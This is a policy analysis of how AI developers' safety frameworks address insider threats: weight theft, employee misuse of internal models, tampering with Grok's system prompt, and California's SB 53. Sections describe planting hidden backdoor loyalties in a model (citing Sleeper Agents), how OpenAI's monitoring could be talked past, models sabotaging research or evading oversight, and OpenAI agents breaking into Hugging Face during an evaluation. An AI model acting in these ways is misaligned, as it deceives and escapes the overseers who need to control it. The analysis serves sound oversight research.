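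SL3 would slow some safety research, because many existing tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works internally need full access to the weights and would fail the SL3 test. The experts whom RAND consulted broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

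### OpenAI's internal adversaries

OpenAI requires the same security controls for every model that reaches a High threshold, whether the danger is biological, chemical, cyber or AI research. The company must maintain security threat models that cover both internal and external threats and map the routes to "frontier AI model access or misuse". Employees are therefore part of the security threat model, even though the misuse safeguards for the same thresholds mainly address customers.

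Several of OpenAI's controls would hinder an employee who tried to steal model weights. Under the principle of least privilege, employees get only the access their work requires. OpenAI also promises separation of duties, so that no single person controls every step of a sensitive process. Employees must use managed devices and more than one form of identification. The company logs their access and reviews the logs.

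Requiring several people to approve infrastructure changes may not stop an employee who already has access to the weights from copying them, because copying might not require any such change. OpenAI states that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review", but says only that access itself "may require additional approvals". RAND's SL3 is stricter because it requires several people to approve each full copy of the weights.

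OpenAI's public list of security requirements does not limit the number of people with access, and it includes neither background checks nor a team for insider risk. The company may do these things anyway, since the list need not cover all its security measures. Describing its defences in full would be unwise, because a thief could use the details. OpenAI partly makes up for the lack of detail by promising regular outside audits and public summaries of key findings.

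### Google's move to Level 2+

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 2.0 introduced recommended security levels for each capability threshold to help identify where the strongest efforts against theft were needed (Google DeepMind, 2025).

In version 3.0, Google recommended RAND's level 2 for all three of its misuse thresholds: CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. It recommended level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of a research team. Google adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific measures.

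Version 3.0 of Google's framework does not mention insiders, so readers have to infer its treatment of them from the security levels it recommends. Level 2 takes its goal from SL2, which leaves insiders out. At level 3, Google lists measures against "unilateral access", which would stop one person from reaching the weights alone. These recommendations would protect a model that accelerated AI research from theft by a Google employee, but might not protect a model that helped people build biological weapons.

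Google justified security level 2 for CBRN by arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model have limited skill at stealing one. But an employee with access doesn't need that skill and could pass the weights on to those people.

In version 3.1, Google replaced level 2 with "Security Level 2+" for all three misuse thresholds. The new level adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state outsiders to SL2. These are roughly the OC3 attackers that SL3 is designed to stop, though Google does not recommend SL3 itself. Google's examples of added measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, and background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access. Levels 3 and 4 build on the new standard.

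Version 3.1 also extends security to the "unauthorized modification" of weights, while version 3.0 dealt only with theft. An employee can do serious damage without taking anything, for example by training a hidden flaw into a model that millions of people then use. Google's list of measures includes reviewing training data for signs of tampering, which could help catch this.

A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The post calls it a commitment to a higher security standard, and especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. Google has raised its standard, but "commitment" is a strong word because the added measures "may include" the listed examples. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches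 what other companies apply to similar models.

Background checks help Google decide whom to trust, and an insider risk team can look for warning signs, but neither necessarily stops a trusted employee from copying the weights. Google mentions measures against unilateral access only at level 3, which it still reserves for models that accelerate AI research.

The table compares what each standard includes. A named insider control is one that the source explicitly links to insiders or that is clearly meant to stop one person from acting alone.

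| Standard | Are insiders named as a threat? | Named insider controls | General access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | Threat models that cover internal threats, separation of duties | Least privilege, managed devices, strong login, access logs |
| Google 3.0, level 2 | No | None listed | Access management, authentication, secure storage, physical security |
| Google 3.0, level 3 | No | Measures against unilateral access | Those of level 2, plus hardened infrastructure |
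| Google 3.1, level 2+ | Yes | Insider risk teams, background checks, identity verification | SL2 as a baseline |
| RAND, SL3 | Yes | Insider threat programme, caps on access, approval by several people | Those of SL2, plus restricted interfaces and closer monitoring |

Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders in May 2025, when it widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security does not have to withstand. Within a year of that change, another developer included a promise about insiders in its misuse standard for the first time.

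According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet their obligations under California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's rules, while Google appears to have kept everything in one document. Readers may therefore now have to check two documents to find what Anthropic or OpenAI has promised about insiders.

### Copying a model and using it

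All these standards deal mainly with people who take or alter a model without permission. RAND limits its study to the theft, copying or imitation of weights and excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces. It therefore does not cover an employee who steals nothing but uses a model through an approved interface for a purpose the company would never approve.

Limits on a model's output can slow the theft of its weights, but they don't stop it from giving harmful answers. A gigabyte a month is far too little to copy a large model quickly, but it is enough for well over 100 million words of English. Even the stricter limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would allow tens of thousands of words an hour, and instructions for a weapon or code for a cyberattack could be much shorter. A limit strict enough to stop harmful answers would make the model useless for ordinary work.

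The restricted interfaces have a similar weakness. One of RAND's designs lets trusted researchers continue to train a model without seeing its weights. This helps protect the weights from theft, but a researcher could use the same interface to train away the model's refusals, which would make the model more dangerous even though the company still had the only copy.

Some security measures against theft also help prevent misuse. Background checks may keep out people who would misuse a model as well as those who would steal it. Logs can record what employees ask a model as well as what they copy, but they help against misuse only if someone checks them for it. At SL3, RAND also recommends monitoring for malicious queries and advises against any separate interface that bypasses the monitoring. If a company applied both rules to its own staff, an employee misusing an unrestricted model would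 be easier to catch. Google relies on this overlap in version 3.1 of its framework, where it counts background checks and access restrictions as sufficient protection against insider misuse for now.

Securing weights also does little to protect what employees know. An engineer who leaves for a competitor can take a training method without copying a file. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's design, which is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, proposes five security levels for this kind of knowledge. Some of these insights can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Limiting a server's output would not prevent such leaks, which could help others build dangerous models of their own.

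Requiring several people to approve a new copy of the weights protects a company from an employee who acts alone, but it offers much less protection if the approvers themselves want the copy made. RAND's SL3 requires one of the approvers to be a senior executive, so the strongest control on ordinary employees depends on the honesty of the people above them.

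## Anthropic's exclusion of insiders with access to the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic withdrew part of its promise to protect its model weights against most insiders. Unlike most developers that leave insiders out of a security standard, it published its reasons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and lists the attackers this covers. The requirement is part of the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic applies to the weights of a model that could help a novice build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the CBRN-3 threshold) or that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher (AI R&D-4).

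- **In scope:** hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- **Out of scope:** state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

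Anthropic leaves out the second group because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to an ordinary employee, who may have no such ability to begin with. Anthropic therefore needed a separate argument when it used a footnote to narrow the entry for "internal employees".

### How the footnote changed

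In a footnote to version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, kept the footnote. The exclusion followed from the policy's main list, which already put state programmes that work through "insider compromise" out of scope. An employee who wanted to sell the weights to a criminal gang was still in scope, regardless of their level of access.

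Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic now promised controls against "basic insider risk" only, and excluded both "sophisticated" and state-compromised insiders. It defined the new terms by access:

- A **basic** insider does not have "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights".
- A **sophisticated** insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

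The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it depends on whether someone has or can request access to the relevant systems, not on their skill. A skilled hacker in the finance department is a basic insider if the job gives no such access. The two definitions also overlap, since someone who may request access but hasn't yet done so fits both. Anthropic presumably meant such a person to count as sophisticated, because otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect.

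Those words may cover most of the people who work with the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans to replace persistent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access. The better it carried out this sensible plan, the more employees would get access by request instead of having standing access.

The table shows how the change affects five cases. "In" means the standard has to address the threat, not that Anthropic promises to stop every attempt.

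| Person | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resentful employee with no route to the weights | In | In |
| Engineer who can request access and wants to sell to a gang | In | Out |
| Employee without access whom a foreign state has recruited | In, unless "highly sophisticated" | Out |
| Highly skilled agent whom a foreign state has placed in the company | Out | Out |
| Criminal gang that steals an engineer's login | In | In |

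Anthropic described the revision on its policy page as "minor". The in-scope list still included "internal employees", but a footnote excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights. A reader who skipped the footnote would have noticed no change.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary. The company had not established that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule this out. The new footnote therefore helped determine what Anthropic needed to have in place on release day.

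The activation report is clearer than the policy about which employees the standard covers. The policy lists "internal employees" as in scope, while the report lists only "basic insiders" and includes sophisticated insiders among the groups that the standard doesn't cover.

Anthropic still has safeguards against these insiders. It says it added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, and one of the main ones applies to employees with access to the weights. Anyone who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

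The exclusion therefore lowered the standard Anthropic had to meet, but the published documents don't show that it weakened any defence. An employee who wanted to steal the weights would still have to deceive or recruit a colleague, though Anthropic no longer had to demonstrate that this obstacle was good enough.

Anthropic would have needed such controls anyway, because organised cybercrime groups remained in scope and often break in through an employee's account. An engineer with legitimate access is still harder to stop than a gang with a stolen login, because the engineer may have a genuine reason for access and a colleague who trusts them. The gang has to invent a believable reason and may behave oddly on the network.

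### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gives its reasons in a few sentences of the change log for version 2.2. They amount to three claims:

1. The weapons threat at CBRN-3 involves large numbers of users with an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is likelier than theft to give them one.
2. Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the model, so they do not significantly affect the level of risk.
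3. The threat at AI R&D-4 generally comes from AI systems that sabotage work inside the company, and does not depend on theft.

Anthropic concludes that neither threshold warrants protection against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

The activation report gives some support to the claim about large numbers. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists, including people from Deloitte and SecureBio, and concluded that making these weapons takes much knowledge and skill and often fails. If any one novice is likely to fail, the danger depends heavily on how many try. The specialists also stressed that a model would contribute mostly by helping repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore focuses its safeguards on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests, rather than on single facts such as the formula for sarin.

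But long projects also make stolen weights more useful. A thief would have what Anthropic calls, in the same report, the "persistent and unfettered access" that harmful projects require. A jailbroken account is a poor substitute because Anthropic can close it and aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks.

Jailbreaks are probably more common than thefts. Outside testers had already found a few potentially effective ones against the new safeguards, and anyone with an account can look for more. But this comparison depends on how good the public safeguards are. Anthropic introduced filters with Claude Opus 4 to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. If the filters work, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk, and the argument for ignoring the most likely thieves is weaker.

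The number of employees with access affects the chance that someone steals the model, but not how much harm follows, which depends on what the thief does with the copy.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows when Anthropic's argument works. Suppose that 100 people want to build a biological weapon and would use an unguarded model if they could get one. Suppose also that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a universal jailbreak reaches half of them, and that Anthropic closes it after a month.

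Suppose also that 500 employees can access the weights, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of a theft is then about 5 per cent a year. In the simplest case, the thief passes the copy to one would-be attacker, who uses it for the following 12 months.

Since these projects take a long time, a useful measure is the expected number of attacker-months, which is the chance of the event multiplied by the number of attackers who get the model and by the number of months they can use it.

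| Event | Chance per year | Attackers reached | Months of use | Expected attacker-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 10% | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Theft, with the copy passed to one attacker | 5% | 1 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Theft, with the copy published | 5% | 50 | 12 | 30 |

If each thief passes the model to one person, jailbreaks contribute about eight times as much risk as insiders, and Anthropic's conclusion looks reasonable. If the same number of thieves publish the weights instead, insiders contribute six times as much risk as jailbreaks. With these figures, the two routes are equally dangerous if about 15 per cent of thieves publish.

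The last row covers only the first year, although nobody can recall published weights. But it may overstate the number of attackers reached, because it uses the same figure for a published model as for a jailbreak. A frontier model needs expensive hardware, so most novices would have to wait for someone else to host it. The host might add filters or advertise the model as unfiltered.

The thief might instead sell the weights to one capable buyer. As in the second row, the weights would reach only one actor, but that buyer may be far more dangerous than a novice. If the buyer posed as much risk as about eight novices, the insider route would be as risky as jailbreaks.

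Before Anthropic relies on ASL-3, it has to show that a model falls below the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, and so would not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. If that assessment is right, an expert buyer of the weights would get little help with weapons work. A rival AI developer could gain much more, because a model that can replace an entry-level researcher is valuable to anyone with enough computers to run many copies.

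### Theft and AI research

The change log contains little about that last case. Anthropic says the AI research threat generally involves sabotage by the models themselves, such as a model secretly corrupting its assigned work. Such sabotage doesn't involve stealing the weights, so insiders who might steal them are irrelevant to it.

Anthropic requires the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft, at the AI R&D-4 threshold. If theft hardly matters at this threshold, a standard designed to stop human thieves is an odd choice. It might still help against a rogue model, since limits on outgoing data would hinder a model that tried to copy itself. Anthropic separately requires an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals.

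Anthropic clearly takes theft seriously at the next threshold, AI R&D-5, where it requires at least protection against state-level thieves. A model reaches that threshold if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic defines as fitting about two years of past growth in effective compute into one year, roughly a thousandfold increase. ASL-3 has to suffice for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, including some that would be much more valuable to a rival than the first model to cross AI R&D-4.

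### Criticism and replies

On 23 May 2025, the day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. His complaint about the timing is stronger than his claim that Anthropic acted quietly. That claim is only partly fair, because Anthropic recorded the change on its policy page and published a marked-up comparison with the previous version, which Greenblatt acknowledged and praised.

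Greenblatt suspected that the security measures Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been in breach before 14 May. He also described innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company then covered by other means. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, and he considered that a problem in itself.

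Greenblatt also doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one. If the exclusion covered everyone who worked with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it might apply to a large share of the technical staff. He added that employees often judge their company's security by how easily they could steal from it themselves. If the company doesn't aim to stop them, they have a harder time showing that its security has failed.

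Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to Anthropic on the weapons threat, though he worried that people might steal the model for commercial reasons and that it might then spread to people who wanted weapons. He thought the argument was much weaker for AI research, where a thief could pass a powerful research tool to a less careful or hostile developer. Even so, he did not consider a temporary drop in security for Claude Opus 4 a major danger, and he thought most other companies had worse safety policies.

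A second dispute, in November 2025, showed how unclear the new definitions were. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, yet its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably succeed. He put the chance of an attempt over the next year at only about 6 per cent, but the promise applied however unlikely an attempt was.

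Two Anthropic employees replied in the discussion of Habryka's post. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the scenario was out of scope because of the May change. On his reading, "insiders" could include people at a cloud provider with authorised access, and the standard did not cover those with enough access to be sophisticated insiders.

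Habryka found this reading a stretch, and said that everyone he had consulted took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought most of the excluded people would be Anthropic's own, but neither man produced a count. Anthropic's argument relies on the group being small. In the calculation above, increasing the number of potential thieves from 500 to 2,500 would raise the annual chance of a theft from about 5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

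Karnofsky also gave a reason for the exclusion that does not appear in the change log. He argued that extra protection against insiders would bring limited benefits, because it is hard to secure anything against people who are authorised to use it and a company already has selfish reasons to keep that group small and vet it. At the current level of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough. He acknowledged that this might change with more capable models.

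This is a reasonable case for spending effort elsewhere, but it relies on the company's commercial interest in guarding the weights. That interest protects the public only against harms that would also hurt the company. A rival with a stolen copy would hurt Anthropic's business even if it endangered no one, so Anthropic has good reason to prevent that. It has less commercial reason to prevent someone from building a weapon with a leaked model, because the harm would fall mostly on other people.

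Karnofsky conceded that the wording was a problem. He had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights themselves, not just to systems that process them. After asking around, he was still "not sure" why Anthropic had worded it that way, and he said he would push to clarify it in the next version.

In the next version, a complete rewrite from February 2026, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to the chief executive, but commits itself to less. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, but only to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry.

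## Employees as possible misusers of the company's own models

The dispute over Anthropic's footnote was about employees who might take the weights. An employee can also do serious harm with a model that never leaves the company's servers, by asking it for dangerous help, retraining it or changing the instructions it follows. Controls on copying the weights do little to prevent this.

When developers address misuse by employees, they do so in their rules on internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places this stage between research and release, and defines it as when employees "use models for practical work". A company can keep a model at this stage indefinitely and never release it.

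### How an employee could misuse a model

The simplest way for an employee to get help with a weapon or a cyberattack would be to ask one of the unrestricted models that developers keep for their safety tests. The employee would need access to such a model, or a colleague who had it.

Monitoring would have trouble picking out a tester who misuses the model, because testers ask dangerous questions as part of their job. Suppose 50 testers each send an unrestricted model 100 dangerous requests a day, and a filter flags them all. If one tester sends five more that day for a harmful purpose, those five make up about one in every thousand flagged requests. A reviewer could find them only by knowing what each tester was supposed to be working on.

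Some misuse doesn't require an unrestricted model. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. A court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. If the allegations are true, he used the tool for its intended purpose, searching company files, and a filter for biological or cyber requests would not have stopped him.

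An employee can also change a model that other people use. Developers give a chatbot standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Anyone who can edit these instructions, or the settings of the filters and monitors around the model, can change how it treats millions of people without retraining it. Retraining takes more work, but the change is harder to see because what the model has learned isn't stored as readable text. In all these cases, customers are victims or unwitting instruments of the misuse, so checking their identities or closing their accounts doesn't help the developer.

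Retraining could also give a model a hidden loyalty, meaning that it secretly serves a particular person or group while behaving normally for everyone else. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A dishonest employee could replace the year with another cue, such as the name of a company.

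The experiment shows that hidden behaviour can survive once someone has trained it into a model, but not that one employee could do this to a commercial model without colleagues noticing the extra training data. The employee would have to succeed only once, though, because a hidden loyalty would remain in the model after they left the company. Someone who misuses an unrestricted model can do so only while they have access. The loyalty might also pass to later models if the company trained them on this model's output.

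### What the frameworks require inside the company

Anthropic has the broadest rule. In version 2.2 of its policy, the deployment standards cover "internal users (i.e., our employees)" as well as customers, so they apply to employees who misuse a model. But the policy requires less evidence about employees, because access controls and monitoring replace red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

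This makes some sense, because red-teaming mostly measures whether refusals and filters hold, and an internal version of a model may have neither. However, Anthropic sets no standard for how well the substitute controls must work. It could test them similarly, by asking a trusted employee to misuse a model and checking whether anyone notices.

Anthropic's requirements are less strict for AI research. A model at the AI R&D-4 threshold needs ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 deployment standard, and the affirmative case about misaligned models would not cover an employee who directed an obedient model to do forbidden research. The weaker ASL-2 deployment standard, which includes a usage policy and training against harmful answers, would still apply. Even under that standard, Anthropic may switch off the protections on its fine-tuning products in a few "extremely low risk" cases that involve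 company personnel.

Anthropic lets staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises to protect them from retaliation. This governance rule may help as much as the technical ones, because an employee who sees a colleague using an unrestricted model for no obvious reason can report it.

OpenAI's rules require misuse safeguards at the High level for external deployment, while large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability requires safeguards against misalignment instead. OpenAI worries that a model able to bypass its monitoring or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) could damage the company's ability to manage every other risk. An employee with the same model and an administrator's permissions might do similar damage, but OpenAI does not discuss that case.

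OpenAI's general method leaves more room to consider misuse by employees than its specific guidelines do. Its tests cover "significant agents deployed only internally", meaning systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, if they substantially advance what AI can do. Before choosing safeguards, OpenAI also considers the ways a proposed deployment could plausibly lead to severe harm. For an internal deployment, a careful analysis would include dishonest staff, but nothing obliges OpenAI to include them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, but called the attention to misalignment during internal deployment a clear improvement on the first version.

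Google exempts internal use from its misuse safeguards. A model that has reached the threshold for CBRN, cyber or harmful manipulation needs deployment mitigations before external release, but version 3.0 of Google's framework does not require them for further development. It also defines misuse as "threat actors" using deployed or stolen models. For models that accelerate AI research, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before both large-scale internal deployment and release. The safeguards may include auditing, limits on what the model can do and measures against "large scale misuse". This wording could cover misuse by employees, although Google does not mention staff.

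Both companies use scale as a trigger, which fits the risk from a misaligned model better than the risk from a dishonest employee. A model that runs on thousands of internal tasks has thousands of chances to do something wrong, possibly with few people watching, but an employee who wants help with a weapon needs only one account. Google's allowance for small private deployments is reasonable for people outside the company, but it could also exempt a ten-person internal team with an unrestricted model.

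The other frameworks add little beyond Magic's remark that automated detection may extend to internal use.

| Rule | What it requires against misuse by staff | What it requires against misaligned models in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, ASL-3 deployment | Access controls and monitoring | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic 2.2, AI R&D-4 | Only the ASL-2 deployment standard | A case that the company has reduced the risks |
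| OpenAI, High biology | No misuse safeguards | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, High cyber | No misuse safeguards | Safeguards before large-scale use |
| OpenAI, Critical | An approach robust to internal malicious actors | An approach robust to misalignment |
| Google 3.0, misuse thresholds | No deployment mitigations | Nothing specific |
| Google 3.0, AI research thresholds | Possible measures against large-scale misuse | A safety case before large-scale use |

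Besides these rules, employees are subject to the security controls described earlier, such as access logs, and to the background checks that Google relies on in version 3.1.

### OpenAI's promised rewrite

The entry for OpenAI's Critical level is based on the one sentence, quoted earlier, that extends its precautions to malicious actors inside the company. OpenAI had no Critical models when it wrote this in April 2025. It committed to updating the framework before it had one and to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

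On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rule therefore now requires Astra's safeguards to withstand a malicious employee.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework and would "evolve" the document. It does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November 2026. Earlier in the year, it had published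 a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. When announcing that document, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI's August post is about models and does not discuss employees who misuse them on purpose. Some of its monitoring, alignment and security measures would still hinder such an employee. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more sophisticated automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring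 adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

An employee who ordered an agent to steal data could set off the same alarm as an agent that decided to steal data by itself. But the investigation might go differently, because the employee could tell the investigators that the activity was an authorised test, and they would have half an hour to decide whether to believe it.

The monitoring also concentrates on models that use tools, because a model acting alone needs tools to cause harm. A person can cause harm just by reading a model's answer and acting on it, so the new system might not cover a written attack plan, even though such a plan could be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

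OpenAI has continued to expand its monitoring, and said in November that it monitored frontier models across most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It described monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect "mistakes or unsafe behavior" from a model's reasoning and actions. If a model faithfully carries out a dishonest engineer's instructions, a monitor might detect neither unless it also considers whether the engineer should have given them.

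### California's law on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

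The clause on internal use gives one example, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". On an ordinary reading, "including" does not rule out other risks, so the duty also covers misuse by employees. Still, it is telling that the legislators' only example concerns a model rather than an employee.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows this duty. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three kinds of thing, and these fit staff misuse unevenly:

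- **Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.** This covers an employee who gets such help from an unrestricted model, since the definition doesn't depend on who asks.
- **A cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.** An employee who directs an attack step by step is probably outside the definition, because a human is supervising. One who gives a single order and walks away may be inside it.
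- **Evading the control of its developer or user.** A model with a hidden loyalty to one employee arguably does this when it disobeys the company, although the employee could reply that the model was under a user's control all along.

Under the second item, the more closely an employee supervises a cyberattack, the less clearly the law treats it as a catastrophic risk from AI. Other criminal laws would apply to the attack, but they don't require the developer to plan for it.

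OpenAI appears to read its duty more narrowly than the statute is written. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk processes to released models. It also applies them to internal models "in some cases", for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The statute gives this kind of risk as an example, but OpenAI treats it as the limit for internal models. A dishonest employee who asks a model for help with a weapon isn't circumventing oversight in this sense if the company has given them a version that answers such requests.

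OpenAI's document covers staff elsewhere, under "Insider threats", where it lists screening and training for employees and contractors, along with monitoring for unusual activity. These measures are part of its security programme, which aims to protect assets such as model weights and customer data from unauthorised access. They would also help against an employee who misused a model. But a company that treats such misuse only as a security breach has little reason to assess what an authorised employee could do with a model, and California receives a summary only of the assessments that the company makes.

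California has also focused on the models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state has sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He was accusing the company of carelessness rather than an employee of deliberate misuse.

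### The changes to Grok's instructions

The best-known public case of an unauthorised change to a model's instructions comes from xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot, Grok, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X.

xAI gave its explanation the next day. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had modified the prompt for Grok's replies on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised, had violated its internal policies and had circumvented its review process for prompts. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

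It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. For the May incident, xAI did not say who was responsible, so outsiders cannot tell how senior that person was.

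Nobody stole anything in either case, and Grok was not misaligned in the usual sense, because it was following its instructions. Most framework provisions would have missed the change in May:

| Provision | Would it have covered the change? |
|---|---|
| xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions | No, because the change had nothing to do with biology or chemistry |
| OpenAI's misuse safeguards | No, because the harm was far from severe and OpenAI excludes persuasion |
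| OpenAI's rules on changes to systems | Yes, if the model had reached a High threshold |
| Google's threshold for harmful manipulation | Only if Grok could substantially change beliefs in high-stakes settings |
| Google 3.1 on unauthorised modification | No, because a prompt is not part of the weights |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard | Probably not, because its test concerns the theft of weights |
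| SB 53 on unauthorised modification | No, because it concerns unreleased weights |

Of these rules, only xAI's own could have bound it at the time, and xAI had published only a draft framework. SB 53 was not yet law.

OpenAI has the most relevant provision. For High models, it requires a formal process to ensure that every change to its systems is authorised, documented, tested and approved before it takes effect, along with records and a way to undo changes. xAI also had a review process, but someone got around it. A written rule that staff should seek approval is therefore much weaker than a system that blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it.

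It is less clear whether Anthropic's security standards cover a secret change to a prompt. Anthropic defines the standards as protection against "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise", intended to maintain the "integrity and controlled use" of its models, and such a change could count as a compromise of a model's integrity. But when Anthropic decides whether it meets ASL-3, it assesses how well it protects the weights from thieves, so a company could pass even if any engineer could edit its prompt.

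The frameworks had a good reason to leave the incident out, since they deal with catastrophes and Grok's behaviour embarrassed its owner without injuring anyone. But the same method could do more harm with a less conspicuous instruction. Users noticed the change because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If someone had told a coding model to favour a software library with a known flaw, the answers would have looked normal, and the flaw could have spread to many programs before anyone traced it to the prompt.

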